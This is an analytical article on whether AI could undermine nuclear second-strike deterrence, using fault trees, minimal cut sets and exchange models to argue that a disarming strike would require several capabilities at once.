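# Modelling AI Threats to Nuclear Second-Strike Forces That Require Several Capabilities at Once

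## What is a nuclear second strike, and how could AI threaten it?

A nuclear second strike is a state's retaliation after a nuclear attack. The initial attack, or first strike, aims to destroy or disable the victim's nuclear forces before the victim can use them. If enough weapons would survive to do the attacker unacceptable damage, the victim has a second-strike capability, and striking it first makes little sense. When two rivals both have that capability, each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. They use the term second-strike stability when neither side sees an advantage in striking first because the other could still retaliate.

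A state's ability to strike back depends on how many of its weapons survive an attack, which may be fewer than it owns. Britain is the clearest example because it relies on submarines alone. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that the single British submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads. An attacker that destroyed every other British weapon but missed that submarine would still face those 40 warheads.

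A counterforce strike attacks an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a perfect counterforce strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours, since a defender with nothing left to fire would have to surrender. Such a strike has so far been close to impossible, and whether AI could make it possible is disputed. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House, explained the stakes in an interview published by the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They observe that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to yield on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. A state that could remove its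 rivals' ability to retaliate would no longer face that limit.

Nuclear weapons have never deterred every kind of aggression. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and so a nuclear threat would not have been credible.

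### How the weapons survive

Nuclear states keep their weapons in four main kinds of place, and each kind escapes destruction in its own way.

A silo is a hardened underground launch tube whose location is known. The missile inside is protected partly because destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and partly because the missile may be launched before the hit arrives. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and silo missiles can react faster than any other part of a nuclear force. Launching them after sensors detect an attack but before it lands is called launch on warning. China appears to be moving towards this posture. According to a US Department of Defense assessment reported by Kristensen and Korda, China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command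 centre within three to four minutes.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire a missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. According to Winter-Levy, this is because the American public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highway. Crews hide the launchers under netting or bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Concealment is their only protection, because a launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker has an accurate, current position for it.

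Ballistic missile submarines, each of which may carry as many as 200 warheads, also survive by staying hidden, and they do it better. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers must rely mainly on sound, and modern boats are designed to be quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to hear that they have collided with one another underwater. In port, however, a submarine is an ordinary fixed target.

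Bombers are the most exposed on the ground. They survive by taking off in time or scattering among airfields. According to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026), Ukrainian drones are thought to have destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, and satellite images from that year showed Russia spreading its bombers over three more bases. A bomber that escapes may still have no nuclear weapons aboard, because Russia does not normally keep them on the aircraft.

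### What the United States, Russia and China have

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split of Russian launchers between silos and trucks comes from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
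| Silo launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range mobile missile, and roughly a third of them have a nuclear role.

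The American, Russian and Chinese forces depend on different kinds of protection. About half of the warheads in the American stockpile are for submarines. More than four-fifths of China's warheads are for land-based missiles, and only 72 are for submarines. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore weaken the American deterrent much more than the Chinese one, and Russia would still have nearly 200 intercontinental missiles on trucks.

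These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to make since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The two governments no longer publish official data under it. The Chinese figures are the least certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, could reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to China's new silos. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its launchers, so the launcher numbers overstate what China could fire at short notice.

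Forecasts deserve even less trust. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Any calculation of what an attacker must destroy is therefore uncertain even before accounting for AI.

### Three routes to removing retaliation

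Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways in which a state could take away a rival's second strike.

The most direct way to threaten a second strike is to destroy the weapons. Strategists call a strike that destroys all of them a "splendid first strike". The attacker must locate every submarine and mobile launcher and hit them at nearly the same time as the silos and air bases, because any weapons that survive can be used to retaliate.

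An attacker could also try to disable the system that would order the weapons' use, with weapons, cyberattacks or both. This system, called nuclear command, control and communications, includes the sensors that report an attack, the posts where leaders decide what to do, and the links that carry their orders to the forces. In the United States it comprises more than 150 separate systems. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to launch if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system. Once switched on, it would enable a launch under certain conditions without any further decision by the leadership. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, describes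 Perimetr as the choice of a regime that had no clear line of succession and did not trust its own officers.

The remaining route is missile defence, which means shooting down what the rival launches. The defender has to detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at about twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and get an interceptor to each warhead, all in under half an hour.

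A state could use more than one of these. Interceptors could shoot down the few missiles that a first strike missed, and disrupting the command system could give the attacker more time to find launchers that were still hidden.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* categorises the threats differently. It groups attacks on weapons with attacks on command, and adds a separate category called escalation management, in which the stronger state never attacks the arsenal. Instead, it extracts concessions that are each too small to justify nuclear war, or uses AI-driven persuasion to talk the rival's leaders out of retaliating. The essay acknowledges the weak point, which is that nobody can say in advance which concession a leader will refuse to make.

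### AI in operation and AI in the laboratory

AI could contribute to any of these routes in two quite different ways, and arguments about nuclear deterrence often run them together.

In one role, AI is a working part of the military system. To search for submarines, software could combine sonar recordings, readings from magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar images of the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface, to find a pattern that no analyst would see in any one of them. Some of this is already routine on land. Long writes that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its first pass over satellite images because there are far too many for people to look at.

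In the other role, AI speeds up research, design and production, and the finished product, such as a cheaper interceptor or a new kind of sensor, may contain no AI. Pimpale's argument relies mostly on this role. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales make up another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this spending is on desk work, which AI might take over.

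The figures support a smaller claim than the one Pimpale makes. Even if AI reduced both items to nothing, the cost of producing and launching things, 31 to 51 percent of spending, would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, these costs would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that they could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference is testing and engineering spread over a short production run. He also thinks defence products have more to save than commercial ones because they involve more paperwork and security-cleared staff. This is plausible, but the forecast depends mostly on it, and some testing requires physical work.

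The two roles also differ in how visible they are to rivals. If a state gets better at analysing data it already collects, other states may never learn of it. Winter-Levy contrasts this with filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, which others would notice and have time to respond to.

States are also putting AI into their own nuclear command systems, which is different from either of these roles. Kristensen and Korda assume that for now this mainly means support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

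A research capability also differs from a fielded one. A state has a research capability when it can make the scientific or engineering advance that a system needs. It has a fielded capability when it has built enough of the system, tested it and put it into service. The gap can be wide even for technology that states have understood for decades. Russia has been building intercontinental missiles since the 1950s, yet its new Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and a test in 2025 failed and badly damaged the launch site. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Kristensen and Korda attribute the American problems to poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning, and the Russian problems to sanctions, weak industry and the competing demands of the war in Ukraine. Better AI might well help with planning, but it is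 harder to see how it would help with sanctions.

### Where analysts stand

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success against submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, without being able to rehearse, while the defender has countermeasures available, many of them cheap. They make an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. They consider that case very uncertain and want governments to take it seriously even if its probability is low.

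Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could break deterrence. He lists six requirements for a successful strike and argues that cost, not the laws of physics, has kept states from meeting them. If AI makes the leading state's hardware much cheaper while its rival's stays expensive, the leader can build faster than the rival can respond.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear forces mainly give a state time, and that their value depends on how the state uses it. The essay gives a disarming strike low odds of success on its own, and somewhat better odds if missile defences back it up. China could probably hold out against the United States, because its AI industry would let it keep renewing its deterrent. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy will decline until its political system collapses, much as the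 Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure.

Much of this disagreement is about pace. Winter-Levy asks whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. Pimpale assumes a lead wide enough that it does. The *Second Strike* essay assumes the same for Russia but denies it for China.

Others doubt that the question can be settled yet, or disagree about how AI affects concealment. Goldstein and Salib are undecided. They report the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent writer on superintelligence, that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They also note that the weapons are simple, run on old technology and are not connected to any network that an outsider could hack. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of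 Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a similar disagreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation expects AI to be at least as useful for deception as for detection, in which case better AI would leave an attacker less sure of what it was seeing.

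## Why would one breakthrough not be enough, and how can the full requirement be written down?

An attacker can stop a single retaliatory missile by destroying it, blocking its launch order or intercepting it. But the rival spreads its missiles across silos, trucks and submarines, and a method that works against one group may not work against another. A state that could locate every submarine would still have to stop the missiles in silos. The attacker can choose which method to use against each group, but it has to stop all of them.

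This is the main reason to doubt that one breakthrough would be enough. An analyst can check whether it holds for a particular pair of states by drawing a requirement tree, a diagram that breaks a goal into parts joined by AND (the attacker needs all of them) or OR (the attacker needs only one).

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Reliability engineers call this kind of diagram a fault tree. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

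The failure that the engineers want to understand, called the top event, is at the top of the tree. Gates connect it to its causes. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs at least one. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) also describes a k-out-of-N gate, which needs at least k of its N inputs. Basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, are at the bottom.

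The engineer then works out the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. Jahanian's example is a safety device with two detection paths and two valves, which fails if both paths fail or both valves fail. One path fails if any of three parts fails, and the other fails if either of two parts fails. Jahanian starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs, keeping the inputs of an AND gate together in one row and opening a new row for each input of an OR gate. This gives seven minimal cut sets, all of them pairs, so no single fault disables the device. Six combine a part from each detection path, and the seventh is the two valves. With Jahanian's failure rates, the valves account for about 95 percent of the total probability of failure, so an engineer would start with them.

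For nuclear forces, the system is the rival's ability to retaliate, and it fails if the attacker can disarm the rival. A minimal cut set is then a combination of capabilities that would let the attacker do this, with none that could be left out. If any set contained only one capability, one breakthrough would be enough.

The defender can use the same tree to find its minimal path sets. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines these as the smallest sets of parts that guarantee the system works if they all work. One example is a hidden submarine with orders its crew can act on and enough missiles that can get through the attacker's defences. To prevent retaliation, the attacker has to break every path set.

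*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees to model how the United States or Russia might launch after misreading a false alarm, and a RAND paper on false alarms puts both countries' pathways in one tree. A deliberate disarming strike is harder to model than an accident because a state that learns of a threat can change its forces, and the analyst then has to redraw the tree.

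### From the goal down to the laboratory

Fewer warheads arriving than the retaliation threshold, the number above which the attacker would count its first strike a failure, is a better top event than the destruction of every enemy weapon, which is stricter than some attackers would require. Pimpale notes in his longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that success depends heavily on whether the attacker would tolerate losing a city or two. He thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing to accept this.

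The analyst has to settle this number early because it determines the gates. Suppose the rival has eight submarines at sea, each with enough warheads to exceed the threshold. The attacker must destroy all eight, which is an AND gate. If the attacker could tolerate or intercept what one submarine launches, destroying any seven would be enough, which is a 7-out-of-8 gate with eight minimal sets.

Below the top event, the analyst traces each operational need to a fielded system, and each system to the research it depends on. For example, Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar satellites and with satellites that measure depth by laser, but writes that only underwater drones could keep track of them. The attacker must detect the submarines, follow them, and hit them before they can fire, so "Destroy the submarines at sea" becomes an AND gate with three inputs. Detection would be an OR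 gate if either type of satellite were enough, but the lasers need clear weather and radar detects a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, so the attacker may need both.

Following the submarines requires a fleet of drones in service. That fleet requires a research advance, because today's drones have trouble operating on their own, but it also requires factories, maintenance crews, communications and exercises. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses that even if AI produced a brilliant weapon design, people would still have to make thousands of decisions to manufacture it and thousands more to turn it into something a military can use. If the analyst left out the fielded system, solving underwater autonomy would look the same as being able to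 follow every submarine.

Some items appear in more than one branch. Pimpale would use the same radar satellites to find mobile launchers, so the constellation counts once in any set that includes both tasks. AI-assisted engineering appears under almost every branch, which is the best argument that a single breakthrough could be important. If AI made engineering cheap, every system on the list could become affordable at about the same time. The attacker would then be more likely to get all of them together, but would still have to build each one.

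### Testing the six requirements

In his article, Pimpale writes that an attacker must do six things simultaneously:

- suppress launch on warning
- locate and destroy submarines
- locate and destroy mobile launchers
- destroy all silos
- defend against surviving missiles
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political resistance to using nuclear weapons

This list is a good inventory, but its six items are not all related in the way a literal reading implies. That reading makes them inputs to one AND gate, whose only minimal cut set contains all six.

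Launch on warning matters mainly because it protects the silos, so suppressing it belongs under the silo branch. Pimpale says the attacker could do this either by using fast-arriving weapons or by disabling the warning and launch process. In his longer study, he calls suppression necessary but not sufficient. However, it is not necessary if the attacker has enough interceptors to stop the silo missiles after launch.

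Missile defence is a more serious exception to the pure conjunction because, as Pimpale himself says, a stronger defence allows a less thorough first strike. The table shows how the other requirements ease as the defence improves, for an attacker that will accept almost no retaliation. Each row is one sufficient combination.

| What missile defence can stop | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|
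| Nothing | Beat launch on warning; destroy every silo, mobile launcher and submarine |
| A few missiles | The same, with a few misses allowed |
| All the missiles on submarines at sea | Beat launch on warning; destroy the silos, the mobile launchers and the submarines in port, with almost no misses |
| The whole arsenal | Nothing, provided the rival can deliver its weapons only by missile |

Bombers would add another branch. Fearon describes only the two extremes, a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, but the combinations in between may be easier to reach than either.

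They also show a limit of simple AND and OR gates, which treat each event as either happening or not. Missile defence depends on quantity, because the same stock of interceptors must stop missiles from every silo, truck and submarine that the attack missed. If the analyst put "or intercept them" under each group separately, the tree would count those interceptors several times. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the defence into levels, as in the table, or by using an exchange model to calculate how many weapons survive and get through.

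Unlike the other items, which concern whether a strike would work, the taboo concerns whether a leader would order one. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands and making an attack easier to contemplate. He acknowledges in his longer study that this does not affect technical feasibility. History also supports treating willingness and feasibility separately. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not use that advantage to strike.

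If the tree includes willingness to attack, a low overall probability could mean that the engineering is very hard, or that it is easy and only a leader's restraint prevents an attack. The defender would need to respond differently in each case. A capability can also matter when nobody intends to use it, since the state that has it could make threats. Willingness still affects the top of the tree, because the retaliation threshold depends on how much damage the attacker would accept.

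### How the target and its alert level change the tree

The number of capabilities an attacker needs depends on its target. Britain has only submarines, usually with one at sea, so if it stood alone its tree would have a single difficult branch, and a breakthrough in finding submarines might be enough. The United States has no mobile launchers to find, but Pimpale puts the usual number of American submarines at sea at eight or nine, each able to carry 20 missiles. China has only six submarines, each able to carry 12, so a defence able to stop a few dozen missiles might remove the need to find them, though it would not do so for the American submarines. Against China and Russia, the mobile launchers may be the harder problem.

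What an attacker must do depends on how alert the target is. Pimpale says that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, so an attacker would know where to aim. He concludes that the hard parts of a surprise attack would be finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before the target can respond. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse, more submarines would leave port and bombers would be ready to take off. The analyst should draw a separate tree for each alert level, because a single tree might combine the small number of submarines at sea in peacetime with the dispersed launchers of a crisis, a situation that would never occur.

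The peacetime tree also needs surprise as an input. An attacker that launches thousands of satellites and interceptors may alarm its rival into raising its alert level, and the tree would then have to include the mobile launchers again. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise some of its preparations but accepts that espionage might expose them.

Hitting everything else is also a large task. Pimpale reports a 2006 analysis by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press of an American strike on Russian forces at low alert. They counted 799 targets and calculated that the strike would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now has 1,770 on missiles or at operational bases. More accurate weapons might reduce the number needed, and Russia's forces have changed since 2006, but knowing where the fixed targets are does not by itself make them easy to destroy.

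Allies add further branches to the tree. If China attacked the United States, NATO's mutual defence commitment would apply to Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks it very unclear whether they would retaliate, but an attacker that wanted near-certainty could not assume they would stay out. The same commitment protects Britain, whose small tree becomes very large if the United States would retaliate on its behalf.

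### Could one advance bypass the tree?

RAND's Jim Mitre took the opposing view in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability across many kinds of mental work) might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at exploiting weaknesses in computer networks that its first attack leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. That would be a great military advantage, but the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mitre also says that, historically, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first, which fits poorly with the idea of a single decisive invention.

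*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. It suggests that some AI-enabled superweapons might erode mutual assured destruction.

A single breakthrough would be enough only if the tree had a minimal cut set with one member. Fearon considers several candidates in a chapter that replies directly to the wonder-weapon idea, and most contain an AND gate. A perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon smuggled into a port or carried by an underwater drone. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defence. A cyberattack would probably disable the rival's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government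 before the system recovered.

Fearon allows one exception, which is mind control. An AI that could manipulate the rival's leaders, or the people who operate its weapons, would not need to find any submarines. He considers this fanciful and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's top five problems if it happened. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes persuasion more seriously. It predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on leaders without AI help, but that AI advisers would probably protect leaders who had them.

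Fearon's case is strong on command systems but weaker on missile defence. A state that had not prepared to smuggle weapons into a rival's territory could not start once the missiles were in the air, so against today's forces a near-perfect shield would be closer to a wonder weapon than he allows. But such a shield could hardly appear suddenly. The *Second Strike* essay cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would take three years to build, and calls that estimate generous.

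A weakness of this method is that it can miss inventions nobody has thought of, a possibility Winter-Levy acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for advanced AI. Fearon replies that if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no way to plan for them. The sensible compromise is to add a branch for unidentified means and report its probability separately. That probability will be little more than a guess, but leaving the branch out would mean assuming it is zero.

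### Having the capability and succeeding with it

Forecasts about disarming strikes often confuse two probabilities. One is the probability that the attacker will have fielded everything in at least one sufficient set by a certain date. The other is the probability that a strike would keep retaliation below the threshold once the attacker had those systems.

Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that a state will have the necessary systems by 2040, and a 90 percent chance that a strike with them would work. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent chance that by 2040 the state will have the systems and that a strike, if ordered, would succeed. This is not the probability of war, because it leaves out whether anyone would order the strike. A leader who already had the systems in 2040 would care instead about the 10 percent chance of unacceptable retaliation.

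This distinction clarifies much of the disagreement between Pimpale and Fearon. Pimpale argues mainly that AI could make the systems affordable, and he estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could break out in two to five years. Fearon argues mainly that a strike with thousands of uncertain steps would be unreliable. They could both be right, in which case a state would acquire all the systems on Pimpale's list and still have good reason not to use them.

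The analyst also has to say how well a system must work before it counts as fielded. If the definition already requires near-certain success, multiplying by a separate probability of success counts the same doubts twice. If it requires only that the equipment exists, the probability of success has to reflect all the doubts about performance.

The attacker may not know that second probability either. Fearon cannot see how even a very advanced AI could estimate it reliably without real-world tests. The argument is more convincing for the strike as a whole than for its parts. A navy can practise following foreign submarines in peacetime and record how often it loses them. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. But no state can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's real submarines, launchers and silos at once while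 the rival tries to respond. The attacker could therefore have good evidence about many of the separate branches but very little about whether they would all succeed together, as the AND gate requires.

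## How good must each capability be?

A requirement tree shows what an attacker must do to each part of a rival's force, but an entry such as "destroy the submarines" could mean destroying nine in ten of them or all of them. Analysts use an exchange model to supply the numbers. They start with the rival's warheads, subtract those the first strike would destroy and those missile defences would stop, and compare the remainder with the retaliation threshold.

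### From one silo to a whole arsenal

Silos are the easiest part to model because the attacker knows where they are. The calculation needs two distances. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The aiming error, which engineers call circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads would land. The textbook formula for one warhead against one silo is:

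chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ aiming error)²)

If the lethal radius equals the aiming error, half of the warheads land close enough to destroy the target, so the chance of destruction is 50 percent. The formula squares the ratio of the two distances because it assumes that misses scatter around the target in a bell curve. When the lethal radius is twice the aiming error, the exponent is four, so the chance of failure is one in sixteen and the chance of destruction is 94 percent. When the lethal radius is three times the aiming error, the chance of destruction is 99.8 percent.

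Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the warhead's yield. Halving the aiming error helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Hardening the silo shrinks the lethal radius, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the silo's hardness. Leitenberg (2026), a Cold War paper newly put online, considers an American missile of moderate accuracy and yield that could threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch. If the Soviet Union hardened the silo to 2,000, the same missile would probably no longer be a threat. By the cube-root rule, this change would cut the lethal radius by nearly half, and a 94 percent chance of destruction would fall to about 54 percent.

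Suppose that only 85 percent of the attacker's missiles work, and that each warhead they deliver has the 94 percent chance of destroying its silo given above. A single warhead aimed at a silo then destroys it about 80 percent of the time. Against 300 silos, the first 300 warheads would leave about 61 intact, a second 300 would leave 12, and a third 300 would leave two or three. This assumes that the failures are unrelated. If the attacker had misjudged how hard the silos were, the second and third warheads would tend to fail wherever the first did.

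No comparable formula exists for mobile launchers and submarines. The attacker must first find them, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green 2019) points out that it must then keep track of them until a weapon arrives. The share destroyed is then the product of the success rates at each step. To destroy 90 percent of the launchers, an attacker that must find, follow and hit each one needs to succeed about 97 percent of the time at each step.

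Once the analyst has a share for each force, the expected number of arriving warheads is a sum. For each force, the analyst calculates:

warheads × (1 − share destroyed) × (1 − share intercepted)

and then adds up the results.

### An invented defender

An imaginary state has 300 single-warhead missiles in silos, 100 more on trucks, and four submarines at sea with 48 warheads each. An attacker destroys 95 percent of the silo missiles and 90 percent of the other two forces. The attacker's missile defences then stop 90 percent of whatever the state launches.

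| Force | Warheads before the strike | Share destroyed | Expected to survive | Expected to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 300 | 95% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Mobile missiles | 100 | 90% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Submarines at sea | 192 | 90% | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 592 | | 44.2 | 4.4 |

The attacker stops more than 99 percent of the defender's warheads, but about four still arrive. The submarines carry a third of the warheads but account for more than two-fifths of the retaliation. The attacker does best against the silos, but they still contribute a third of the retaliation because there are so many of them.

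### The spread around the average

An average of four is a poor forecast because a submarine's 48 warheads survive or are lost together. If the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of the four boats, it destroys all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When it does, about 2.5 warheads arrive on average, all from land.

The attacker misses exactly one boat 29 percent of the time. That boat alone lands about five warheads even after 90 percent interception, which brings the average total to about seven. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, two or more boats escape and the average total is 12 or higher.

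The attacker would need a nearly 99 percent chance of catching each boat to have a 95 percent chance of catching all four. If there were eight boats, roughly the number the United States usually has at sea, a 90 percent chance of catching each would give only a 43 percent chance of catching them all.

How much this matters depends on the retaliation threshold. The next table gives the chance that the strike on the invented defender stays within various limits, assuming that only weapons on the same boat survive or are destroyed together.

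| Most arriving warheads the attacker would accept | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | more than 99% |

An attacker willing to accept five warheads getting through would have a 30 percent chance of failing, even though the average of 4.4 is below its limit. An attacker that would accept none would almost certainly fail. Raising interception to 99 percent would reduce the average to 0.4 warheads, but there would still be a one-in-three chance that at least one gets through.

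Large numbers of silos create a similar difficulty. According to Pimpale, a secret US government study found in 1983 that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even if the attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each silo, about 14 would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none survived would be less than one in a million.

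The chances of catching each submarine might not be independent. A sensor that worked against one submarine might well work against all four, and a flaw in it might let all four escape. In the extreme case, "90 percent" would mean a 90 percent chance of catching all four and a 10 percent chance of catching none. The average would be the same as if the chances were independent, but the attacker would be more likely to catch all four, and the failures would be much worse, with about 19 warheads landing from the submarines alone. An analyst who reports only the average share destroyed leaves out how likely and how severe the failures are, which would matter greatly to the attacker.

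### Trading finding against intercepting

Better missile defences can make up for poor submarine hunting, up to a point. The table keeps the same results against land-based missiles and varies the share of submarine warheads destroyed. The last three columns give the interception rate needed to keep the average number of arriving warheads to one, five or 20.

| Share of submarine warheads destroyed | Total surviving the strike | Rate needed for 1 arrival | For 5 | For 20 |
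|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 217 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 121 | 99.2% | 95.9% | 83.5% |
| 75% | 73 | 98.6% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| 90% | 44 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 25 | 96.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

An attacker that accepts five arrivals can let through 2.3 percent of the warheads if it finds no submarines, and 4.1 percent if it destroys half of them. The share it can let through is almost twice as large in the second case, even though the interception rates in the first two rows are similar.

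A breakthrough against submarines would not be enough on its own to hold the average number of warheads getting through to five. In the bottom row, an attacker that destroyed every submarine would still need to intercept 80 percent of the warheads launched at it, because it missed 25 land-based missiles. In the top row, an attacker that made no progress against submarines could reach the same average only by intercepting nearly 98 percent of 217 warheads.

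The interception rate can also depend on the number of warheads, so a defence that stops 90 percent of 20 warheads may not stop 90 percent of 200. Pimpale puts the present American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing three at each warhead would stop about 91 percent if the misses were independent, but the stock would cover only 14 warheads. An attacker that finds more submarines needs a lower interception rate and fewer interceptors.

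### Lieber and Press's calculations

*The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) applied a model of this kind to an American strike on Russia's actual forces. It assigned an average of between three and four warheads to each target and assumed a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia's submarines were assumed to be in port, its bombers on a few runways, and its mobile missiles in garrison, and Russia could not launch anything before the first warheads landed. The paper concluded that this attack would have a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. According to *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website about Russian forces, success meant destroying every Russian strategic launcher.

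The article caused an uproar in Russia. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that commentators there dismissed its logic and method, then speculated about why it had appeared. Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, raised more specific objections in letters to the journal. In one letter, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that the assumptions predetermined the result. If Lieber and Press had given Russia the same advantages, he wrote, only the American submarines at sea would have survived, and their article would have described Russian primacy.

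Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics had questioned the finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. That is true of the arithmetic, but Wirtz had objected to the inputs, and the invented defender shows how much depends on them. One assumption about warning time can matter more than how carefully accuracy and hardness are estimated. If the defender launched a tenth of its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads landed, the number of surviving silo warheads would rise from 15 to about 44. If it launched all 300 in time, the number of warheads arriving would rise from four to 33 at the same interception rate.

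Wirtz also pointed to omissions in the model. The modelled strike did not target Russia's command posts, so the survivors might have been able to organise a ragged retaliation. Russia could also have used hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons against American allies and bases in Europe and Japan. An exchange model includes only the weapons the analyst puts into it, and every omission of this kind makes the attack look more effective.

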